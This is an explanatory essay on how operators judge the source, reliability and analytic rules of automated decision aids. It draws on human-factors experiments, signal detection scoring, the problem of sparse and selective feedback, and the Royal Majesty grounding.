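# Automation transparency: how operators judge the source, reliability and rules behind automated advice

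## What an operator needs to know about an automated aid

An automated aid is a system that gives a person information, an assessment or a recommendation. Some aids warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close, and others help military staff choose which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the aid and is responsible for the decision. Few aids are right every time, so the operator has to judge each time whether to act on the output. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, mostly discuss this problem in terms of transparency, which is the degree to which the interface lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

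An operator can ask about the source of an automated aid's data, the aid's reliability and its analytic rule. The source is the sensor, database, document or person that supplied the data. Reliability is the proportion of cases in which the aid is right, overall or under stated conditions. The analytic rule is the procedure that turns the inputs into an output, including the weight it gives each input.

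An answer to one of these questions rarely answers the others. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If an enemy compromises the ground sensors, an operator who knows the robot depends on them can take over and navigate manually. The robot's good past record would not help, because it dates from when the sensors were sound. Neither would a full account of how the robot combines the data, because that procedure is still working as designed. Similarly, even if the data are sound and the rule is clearly stated, an operator needs a count of right and wrong answers to judge whether the rule gives good ones.

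### The uninhabited-vehicle task

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have built a series of experiments around one task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a version in which 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. The screen shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The participant must pick the better vehicle by comparing their time to destination, discoverability (how easily third parties could detect the vehicle) and fuel consumption. Lower is better on each. Each mission sets how much these three capabilities count, for example 45, 45 and 10 percent. The map also shows four environmental factors, such as rain, and labels each with the capability it affects and by how much. A factor matters only if it lies on a vehicle's path.

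A decision aid called the Recommender analyzes all this and labels the vehicle it recommends Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B. Feedback then shows whether the Recommender and the participant were each right.

An invented mission shows how the pieces combine. A thunderstorm on Vehicle 1's path adds 14 minutes to its journey.

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better |
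|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 30 + 14 = 44 | 34 | Vehicle 2 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 20 | 35 | Vehicle 1 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 50 | 40 | Vehicle 2 |

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it is better on capabilities that together carry 55 percent of the weight. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) classes such weightings as hard because the participant has to add weights. With weights of 80, 10 and 10, the participant only has to check which vehicle is better on the capability with the largest weight.

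The Recommender can go wrong by leaving out a relevant factor or miscalculating its effect. If it leaves out the storm, Vehicle 1 appears to arrive in 30 minutes, gets 90 percent of the weight and wrongly becomes Plan A. If it counts the storm but adds 10 minutes instead of 14, Vehicle 1 still comes out slower and the recommendation is correct. The experimenters deliberately included harmless errors like this in a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever they noticed an error.

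In this task, the question about source is which facts went into the calculation. A participant who can see that the Recommender left out the storm knows that its answer rests on incomplete data. The question is easier here than outside the laboratory, because the map and the alerts window list every factor and participants are given no reason to doubt them. Outside the laboratory, the storm report itself may be old or false.

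In the 2024 version, the Recommender named the right vehicle on 75 percent of missions. Participants were told only that it was "reasonably reliable" and had to work out the rest from feedback. Such phrases are vague. Gegoff and colleagues used "reasonably reliable" for an aid that was right 65 percent of the time and "highly reliable" for one at 90 percent, while Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used "highly reliable" for one at 80 percent. An overall figure can also hide wide variation. The 75 percent in the 2024 version was an average over missions on which the Recommender was right 90 percent of the time and others on which it was right 60 percent of the time, and only half of the participants saw a label that distinguished the two.

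The experimenters varied how much of the analytic rule the screen showed. The low-transparency display was a table with taller rows for capabilities that had more weight. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender had scored as better on each capability, along with a bar graph of the scores. Symbols above each bar showed which factors the calculation included, with the amount added or subtracted for each. In the invented mission, a participant could compare this graph with the map and find that the storm symbol was missing above the bar for Vehicle 1, which is a fault in the inputs, or that the graph had a 10 where the map has a 14, which is a fault in the arithmetic. The experiments were designed to measure whether people make such comparisons in practice and decide better as a result.

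### Seeing into and seeing through

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two opposite senses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Seeing-through is the ideal in teleoperation, where a person controls a distant robot. Fast links and immersive displays let the operator handle the remote scene without noticing the automation in between. Seeing-into makes the automation itself visible, which operators need when they must decide whether to accept its advice. A Recommender that participants forgot about would meet the seeing-through ideal, but they would not check its calculations.

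Even writers who use "transparency" to mean seeing into a system disagree about whether it belongs to the interface or to the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as how well the interface supports the operator's comprehension of an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) defines it as the operator's awareness of those things. The second definition makes it impossible for an experiment to find that transparency fails to inform, because a display that nobody understands would not count as transparent. Defining transparency by the interface lets researchers vary what the screen shows and measure what the operator takes in.

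Several related terms overlap with transparency. Observability is partly an older name for the same idea, as Tatasciore and colleagues noted in 2025. Authors who distinguish the two usually use observability to mean whether the operator can read the automation's current state. An autopilot that displays its mode is observable even if the panel doesn't show why it is in that mode. Explainability is how well a person can follow why the aid produced a particular output, and it mostly concerns the analytic rule. A label that gives the age of a sensor reading adds to transparency without explaining how the aid reasoned.

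Trust belongs to the operator rather than the aid. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work draws on heavily, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may doubt it but still prefer it to their own weak manual skills.

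Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, surveys interpretability, explainability and transparency together as "assurances", meaning properties or behaviours of an artificial agent that raise or lower a user's trust. This grouping is useful for a survey, but it can suggest that a good display is one that raises trust. Chen and colleagues reject that idea, since an operator who learns that an aid is unreliable ought to trust it less. Lee and See instead recommend appropriate trust, which they divide into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and the aid's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability; an operator with poor resolution would trust a 65 percent Recommender and a 90 percent one about equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only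 to the system as a whole. A higher average on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a display works.

### Three frameworks for what to show

Designers who want to make an aid transparent have mostly drawn on three lists of what the operator should see.

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether they intended it for the present use. Process is how it operates, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Performance is what it does and has done, including its reliability and predictability. Operators also infer one from another, guessing at the mechanism when they see only results, or estimating performance when they understand the mechanism. When these inferences clash with what they observe, they trust the automation less. The practical advice is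 to show past performance and how it depends on the situation, reveal intermediate results in a form operators can understand, state the intended range of use, and simplify the algorithms where possible.

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which involves perceiving the elements of a changing environment, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. Chen and colleagues adapted this into three levels of information about the agent. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions, Level 2 its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and Level 3 its projections, with their likelihood of success and their uncertainty. Under time pressure, an operator may do well enough with the proposed action and projected outcome, without the reasoning. Skipping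 the reasoning may also limit workload, the mental effort that a task demands, which Chen and colleagues expected fuller displays to increase.

Lyons's list, written for robots, is broader. He groups what a robot should convey about itself into four models: an intentional model (why it exists and the principles on which it treats people), a task model (its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors), an analytical model (the principles behind its decisions) and an environment model (terrain, weather, hostility and time limits as the robot registers them). He adds that the robot should also show what information it has about the human: who is responsible for which tasks, and whether the operator is overloaded, distressed or tired.

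Set against the operator's three questions, the frameworks compare as follows.

| Framework | Source | Reliability | Analytic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, process, performance | No heading | Past record, by situation | Algorithms and intermediate results |
| SAT model | No level | Within Level 3, beside forecasts | Level 2 |
| Human-robot model | By example only | Estimates for the present context | General principles |

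The three papers cover the source of data least well. Lee and See cite an experiment in which brighter signals marked the more reliable sources and participants gave those sources more weight, but their advice to designers doesn't mention where data came from. Chen and colleagues describe a display that coloured each piece of contextual information green, yellow or red according to sensor quality and age, but they discuss it under Level 3, which covers outcomes, where a designer interested in provenance is unlikely to look. Lyons gives the clearest example of the problem, a case of compromised ground sensors, but he uses it to show why operators should understand the robot's analysis and doesn't make the origin of data a separate requirement.

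Another weakness of the SAT model is that Level 3 combines forecasts about the world with the aid's own chance of error. The high-transparency display in the vehicle task counts as Levels 1, 2 and 3 because it shows the projected effect of each environmental factor, even though it doesn't show how often the Recommender is right. Tatasciore and colleagues noticed this overlap and treated the aid's confidence in its own advice as separate from transparency. A designer can therefore meet all three levels without giving the aid's error rate, leaving the operator to learn it from experience.

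Lyons handles reliability better in one respect, because he wants it stated for the current conditions. If a search area is mountainous and the robot's sensors detect signs of life poorly in such terrain, the operator should learn this before sending the robot. He does not ask for a record of past performance that would let anyone check the estimate. For the analytic rule, he mainly has in mind background knowledge, much of it taught in training. That would tell a participant how the Recommender generally combines weights and factors, but not that it left out this storm.

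The experimental evidence has the same gaps. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, of which eight used displays based on the SAT model and one used Lyons's model. Experimenters have therefore tested displays of reasoning and projections far more than displays of sources.

### Scoring the operator's decisions

Misuse is accepting wrong advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Misuse and disuse can be measured separately with two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the remainder is disuse. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, and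 the remainder is misuse. Chen and colleagues point to a further outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides the aid but then makes a different mistake. This can't happen in the vehicle task, because Plan B is right whenever Plan A is wrong.

A single percentage of correct decisions would hide what matters. A participant who accepted Plan A every time, without looking at the map, would score 75 percent with a 75 percent reliable Recommender. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two things that such a score mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the operator tells good advice from bad. Bias, written c, is how strongly the operator leans towards agreeing or disagreeing whatever the quality of the advice. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on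 the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice accepted, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate.

With the high-transparency display, participants in the 2024 experiment had an average hit rate of 0.91 and an average correct rejection rate of 0.73, which makes the false alarm rate 0.27. Since z(0.91) is 1.341 and z(0.27) is −0.613, d′ is 1.341 + 0.613, or about 1.95, and c is −½ × (1.341 − 0.613), or about −0.36. A d′ of zero would mean that participants could not tell good advice from bad, and a negative c means that they tended to agree with the aid. If 75 of 100 missions had correct recommendations, participants with these rates would reject about seven correct recommendations (disuse) and accept about seven wrong ones (misuse).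 The two counts are similar, despite error rates of 9 and 27 percent, because wrong advice is rarer.

A bias towards agreement is not a fault in itself. An operator with the same d′ and no bias would accept about 84 percent of the correct advice and reject about 84 percent of the wrong advice, and so would get about 84 missions in 100 right. The biased operator gets between 86 and 87 right. When an aid is right three times in four and the two kinds of error are equally serious, the best value of c for this level of sensitivity is about −0.56, which is further towards agreement than participants went. The best value would be different if accepting wrong advice killed people and rejecting correct advice only wasted fuel.

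Tatasciore and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each participant and then averaged them, which gives about 2.15 and −0.39. These differ slightly from the values calculated from the average rates because z is not linear. The researchers also had to adjust perfect scores, for which z is infinite, so a participant who accepted none of the 25 wrong recommendations in a block received a false alarm rate of 0.02 instead of zero. The definition of a hit also varies across the series. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant accepted the correct plan and also correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle without noticing the miscounted storm therefore scored a hit in 2024 but would not have scored one in 2023.

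## What sparse feedback takes away from the operator

An operator can get feedback about an automated aid at two times. While the aid works, its displays, sounds and movements may show what it is doing. Later, the operator may learn whether its answer was right, which researchers call outcome feedback if the operator learns nothing else. Either kind can be missing while the other is plentiful. An autopilot may hold an aircraft level for hours with no obvious sign of how hard it is correcting, although the crew will know at once if the aircraft tips over. A hiring formula may show all its arithmetic, but the manager waits months to learn how the new employee performs and never learns how the rejected candidate would have done.

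Operators who lack the first kind of feedback have trouble noticing that something is going wrong in the current case. Without the second kind, they cannot directly find out how often the aid is right.

### The silent autopilot

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses this case to argue that such accidents come from a lack of continual feedback to the people in charge, not from too much automation.

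Norman also describes a fuel leak that an airline crew reported in 1987. The autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance between the wings, and the crew investigated only because the second officer noticed and mentioned that the level was dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be in use. Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would not have been flying in either case, but a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably have remarked on it.

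His remaining case did not involve automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain didn't answer the first officer's callouts, but he rarely answered anyone, so the silence didn't alarm the first officer.

Norman concludes that automation has reached an awkward middle level, where it can take over the work but cannot comment on it as a colleague would. He says designers should make it either simpler or more capable. In his view, they leave feedback out because the equipment does its job without it, so the design seems finished.

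The argument depends on poor feedback being a separate fault from automation. The Cape Cod crash shows that operators can lose track of what is happening even without automation, but it doesn't show that automation is harmless. Norman's own remark about designers suggests that automating a task tends to remove feedback unless someone deliberately restores it. Lee and Seppelt give two examples in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. Automatic lane keeping may take away the forces a driver feels through the steering wheel, and paper-mill operators who moved from the plant floor to a control room lost the vibrations, sounds and smells they had relied on.

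Norman also assumes that human colleagues speak up, but his own evidence is mixed. In a United Airlines simulator study he cites, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the crews already had the information. Autopilots move the same controls that pilots use, so during the fuel leak the control wheel had visibly turned to the right. Norman admits this, and adds that when he took part in an informal replay in a NASA simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the incident report. "Feedback" in this argument therefore has to mean information that the operator takes in. By that definition, every unnoticed fault is a failure of feedback, and no accident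 could count against the thesis. Bhaskara's definition of transparency as the operator's awareness has the same flaw.

The thesis can be tested if a designer specifies the signal in advance, such as a message that the autopilot is correcting more than it was when the crew engaged it. An experiment could then compare crews with and without the message. Norman thought any competent programmer could write such a message for a known problem, but that nobody in 1989 knew how to do it for problems in general, or how to avoid irritating the crew.

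### The monitor's impossible task

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, is less hopeful about what feedback can achieve. She writes mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automated process and takes over when it fails. She argues that this arrangement leaves operators with a job they cannot do, partly because it deprives them of the knowledge the job requires.

She says operators learn how a process behaves only by using what they know and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching doesn't stick without practice. Many of the people monitoring plants in her day had once run them by hand, and she reports a concern that later generations would lack their skills. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone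 who has to take over suddenly must act without it.

Attention is a further problem. Bainbridge says, citing vigilance experiments, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

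Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, human judgement is a poor standard for those decisions.

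That conclusion holds only if checking a decision is about as hard as making it, and checking is often easier. In the uninhabited-vehicle task, a participant who can't work out all the scores can still see that the storm is missing from the Recommender's graph. Participants with the high-transparency display had 25 seconds for each decision and rejected 73 percent of the wrong recommendations. Bainbridge in effect allows for this, because where people must check the details, she wants the computer to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is somewhat less efficient. Her argument is strongest for aids that combine more evidence than a person can and work too fast to follow.

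Bainbridge agrees with Norman that automation can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it, and that equipment should detect unusual corrections. Unlike Norman, she doubts that better displays would be enough, because she expects operators to ignore a screen that exists to reveal a fault that almost never happens.

### Errors with accurate gauges in view

Some early experiments on automation bias are relevant to this disagreement. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't signal it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

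In one experiment, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone, and responded to waypoints on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. This group knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The rarity of the events can't explain the difference, since both groups saw the same ones and each trial lasted only about eight minutes, well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit for sustained attention. The aid seems to have made people look less. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and participants followed an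 average of 3.92 of these instructions. The aid still helped overall. Participants with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Doubts about the aid did not prevent these errors. The aid announced 94 percent of events, but participants believed on average that it announced about 81 percent. Anyone who believed this and knew the gauges were never wrong had good reason to check them. Participants made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for monitoring.

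In a second experiment, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did training that told people they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged.

The result for pairs fits poorly with Norman's picture of a crew that keeps itself informed by talking. It tests that picture only indirectly, because the second student worked alongside the aid instead of replacing it and also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Both experiments support Bainbridge's doubt about displays, since the participants had accurate gauges on the same screen and often didn't use them.

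### What a record of right and wrong answers can teach

An operator who always learns whether the aid was right can keep a tally, but a short tally gives only a rough estimate of the aid's reliability. Suppose an aid has been right in 18 of its first 20 cases. If the operator initially considered every reliability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives a 95 percent chance that the true figure is between about 70 and 97 percent. The aid could therefore be wrong anywhere from about three times in a hundred to three times in ten. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time would be right at least 18 times in about a fifth of all runs of 20 cases.

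Longer records help, but slowly. Over 100 cases, a 90 percent aid gets 90 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and an 80 percent aid gets 80 right, with a standard deviation of 4. An operator who assumes that an aid scoring 86 or more is the better one will be wrong 7 or 8 percent of the time with either aid. So telling the two apart takes about 100 scored cases, and the aid's reliability has to stay the same throughout.

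Alarms are harder to judge because the events they detect are usually rare. Suppose an alarm sounds in 95 percent of dangerous cases and 5 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of cases are dangerous, 10,000 cases will on average include 100 dangerous ones, 95 of which set off the alarm, and 9,900 harmless ones, 495 of which also set it off.

| | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | Share in which the alarm is right |
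|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 9,405 | 99.9% |

The alarm is right in 95 percent of all cases but in only 16 percent of the cases in which it sounds. The overall figure is little use to an operator, since an alarm that never sounded would be right 99 percent of the time. The operator experiences five false alarms for every real one. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, explain that designers set alarm thresholds low to miss as few events as possible, and that the resulting false alarms can lead operators to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon. The operator learns very little about missed events from experience, because there are only five in 10,000 cases.

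Operators can learn even less about the analytic rule from outcomes. In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) used a formula that weights a cognitive ability test at 50 percent, a conscientiousness test at 40 percent and an interview at 10 percent. The table applies this formula to one of their sample pairs, A and B, and to an invented pair, C and D. The last column uses a different rule, which swaps the weights of the ability test and the interview.

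| Candidate | Ability | Conscientiousness | Interview | Score, weights 50/40/10 | Score, weights 10/40/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 55 | 19 | 60.4 | 38.8 |
| B | 86 | 59 | 98 | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 30 | 72 | 48 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 90 | 63 | 75 |

Both rules rank B above A, because B is better on all three measures, but they rank C and D differently. If applicants who do well on one measure usually do well on the others, most pairs will be like A and B, and a manager could watch the formula for years without discovering which measure determines its rankings.

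The size of this effect depends on how correlated the inputs are. Suppose one rule picks the candidate with the higher score on a first test, and another rule uses only a second test. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the two rules pick the same candidate with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. They agree on 86 percent of pairs at a correlation of 0.9 and on half at zero. The rules would disagree more often if something weakened the correlation, for instance if weak applicants began paying for coaching on one test.

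Real prediction methods can also be too close in accuracy for an operator to tell apart from a few cases. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, built an equation that used five facts about a person to predict whether they thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. It was right for 74 percent of new cases. The person's view of premarital sex alone gave the right prediction for 70 percent, and whether they drank alcohol alone did so for 69 percent. By the standard used above for the 80 and 90 percent aids, an operator would need about 1,000 scored cases to tell a 74 percent record from a 70 percent one.

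### Learning only about accepted advice

All of this assumes that the operator always learns the result. Often the operator learns it only after accepting the advice, which makes the feedback selective. For example, a bank that rejects an aid's advice to lend never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid.

The vehicle task shows how much feedback limited to accepted advice can distort an operator's view of an aid's reliability. Participants in the 2024 experiment learned the result of every mission, but suppose they had learned it only after accepting the Recommender's plan. With the high-transparency display, they would have accepted about 68 of every 75 correct recommendations and about 7 of every 25 wrong ones. Because they would have rejected most of the wrong advice, about 91 percent of the recommendations they accepted would have been right. The aid would therefore have seemed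 91 percent reliable, though only 75 percent of its recommendations were correct. Participants also wouldn't have learned that they had rejected about seven correct recommendations, so they could have kept making that mistake indefinitely. An operator who accepted advice at random would see fewer results, but those results would give an unbiased estimate of the aid's reliability.

Operators are also likely to become overconfident when failures are filtered out of the record. Sieck and Arkes cite Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 argument that confidence depends largely on how often people get positive feedback and much less on how often they get negative feedback.

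Selective attention can also preserve a bad first impression. *most people dont trust automation*, a post from a laboratory at Dalhousie University, describes an experiment with an aid that improved from 50 to 100 percent reliability over 300 trials. Trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. The post suggests that users learned early to ignore the advice and stopped checking it, so they never saw it improve. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not prove it because nobody received direct feedback on performance. A proper test would show one group the result of every recommendation and another group only the results of those they accepted.

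### Experiments on outcome feedback

The calculations above describe an ideal observer who forgets nothing. Real people can at least make coarse distinctions between more and less reliable systems. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that people noticed how accurate a system was and adjusted their trust, which rose when accuracy was above about 70 percent and fell when it was below. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, people who had watched a model at work trusted it more when it was 90 percent reliable than when it was 60 percent reliable. They also trusted the 60 percent model less on a letter it handled worse than another. They made no such distinction for the 90 percent model, perhaps because it made too few errors for them to see a pattern.

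*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) followed 75 people through 40 trials and found that failures changed their trust more than successes did. The order and type of cases can also affect trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The clinicians also rated wrong recommendations lower before they saw any feedback on them, so they were relying on their own knowledge as well as on results.

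Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether outcome feedback helps people use an aid. They asked 80 students to sort products into intact and faulty by the length of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students had an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.79. Half then worked with a good aid (90 percent correct, d′ = 2.6) and half with a poor one (70 percent correct, d′ = 1.05). Within each half, some students learned after each of 200 decisions whether they had been right, and the others did not.

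Feedback raised the combined performance of student and good aid from a d′ of 2.00 to 2.48, which is still lower than the students would have achieved by copying the aid every time. With the poor aid, d′ was about 1.6 with or without feedback, worse than the students had done alone. Even with feedback, they didn't learn to ignore the advice. Feedback also had no effect on trust, perhaps because everyone had already completed 80 training trials with feedback. That is plenty to tell a 90 percent aid from a 70 percent one, and trust ratings after training did differ between the two. The experiment therefore compares more feedback with less, and may understate what feedback does for a complete beginner.

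An aid's reliability is harder to judge when it changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people use an aid to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, in a ratio of 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial. The group that started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability.

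Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilized trust, because trust had fallen in both groups in an earlier experiment without feedback. But their experiment had no group without feedback, and in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), trust also stayed flat in a similar task without feedback. It is therefore doubtful that feedback stabilized trust.

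The 2024 experiment also measured reliance. Participants answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. When the aid disagreed with them, they tended to switch more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

If people can track an aid's reliability without feedback, they probably do it by comparing its advice with their own judgement. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a perfect aid on 70 percent of trials and with one that guesses at random on 50 percent. Someone who is only guessing will agree with any aid half the time, and so cannot learn its reliability this way. Outcome feedback therefore matters most to operators who are least able to judge for themselves.

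Experienced people don't necessarily make better use of feedback. Thiele and colleagues recruited 900 people with at least two years of hiring experience and gave them 20 pairs of candidates, along with the formula described above. Participants saw how far off their own predictions had been, how far off the formula's had been, both, or neither. Feedback had no significant effect on how often their choices matched the formula's.

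Twenty noisy cases may have been too few for participants to judge the formula. In one example of the feedback, the participant's predictions for two candidates were off by 6 and 47 percentage points, and the formula's by 6.9 and 22.1. The formula did slightly worse on the first candidate and far better on the second, so a participant who wanted to distrust it could point to the first.

Sieck and Arkes gave people more trials and still found little benefit. In their first experiment, 114 students predicted the views of 120 prospective jurors, and then another 60, on the question about terminally ill patients, stating their confidence each time. Half saw the correct answer after each of the first 120 predictions. Some could also click a button to see what the equation predicted, and knew that it had been right for 77 percent of the people whose data were used to build it.

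On the last 60 jurors, students with access to the equation were right 65 percent of the time whether or not they had received feedback, and both groups were overconfident by 11 or 12 percentage points. Students who had received feedback looked at the equation on 30 percent of trials and the others on 43 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterwards, students estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those without feedback said 61 percent and those with feedback said 49 percent, but the true figure was about 25 percent for both groups. Feedback had reduced the overestimate, but students who received it still gave a figure about twice the true one.

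One explanation is that feedback on a single case is misleading when even the best strategy often fails. Sieck and Arkes note that people tend to change their approach after a wrong answer, and so may abandon a good one. In a second experiment, with 148 paid participants, a graph comparing each person's confidence with their accuracy also had no effect, although a summary should avoid this problem. People did consult the equation more when they were asked every 40 trials whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with it, but they remained just as overconfident.

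The third experiment made the summary harder to ignore. After 60 trials without the equation, half of the 75 students saw the graph, then had to enter their average confidence and accuracy from memory and say how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They couldn't continue until their answers were right. When the equation became available, these students looked at it on 68 percent of trials, compared with 48 percent for the others, and their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for the others. They had learned how often they themselves were wrong, but nothing new about the equation's reliability. They still did worse than the equation, which was right for 74 percent of the cases set aside for testing.

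## Showing where the information came from

Even an aid with a long and accurate record can go wrong when its data source changes. Navigation systems often combine readings from several sensors into one figure (data fusion), and many have a fallback that replaces the normal input if it fails. Both are useful, because a ship's officer wants one position rather than four, and a rough position is usually better than none. But a single figure doesn't show which sensors produced it. If the display looks the same after the fallback takes over, the officer has no reason to trust the position less.

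### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions that a GPS receiver calculated from satellite signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure.

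The receiver then switched to dead reckoning. It started from the last known position and added the distance and direction travelled, using data from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. This method did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" (meaning that it had no satellite solution) on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind a wall and about 15 feet from the console where the officers worked. It could also trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. The console kept showing positions exactly as before. The officers read the receiver every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart, and they knew what the letters meant, but none of them noticed the letters until after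 the grounding.

The autopilot also did not detect the receiver's switch from GPS to dead reckoning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the trade association behind the data standard explains that the standard had no code for dead reckoning as an operating mode. Raytheon, which made the receiver, therefore labelled its positions "GP", for GPS, in both modes, and marked the dead-reckoned ones "invalid" in a separate field. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank positions or stop updating them, so it had not programmed the autopilot to read that field.

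To catch bad positions, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. When the receiver had satellite data, the check compared two different kinds of measurement. After the cable separated, the receiver also used dead reckoning, based on the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot's, so the two positions matched almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. Meanwhile, wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot, which added up to 17 nautical miles in 33 hours.

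The crew had often seen short GPS disturbances, which they called "chopping". These usually set off the loud alarm and made the radar map jump around. The NTSB thought that when neither happened this time, the officers probably took it as a sign that the satellite data were good.

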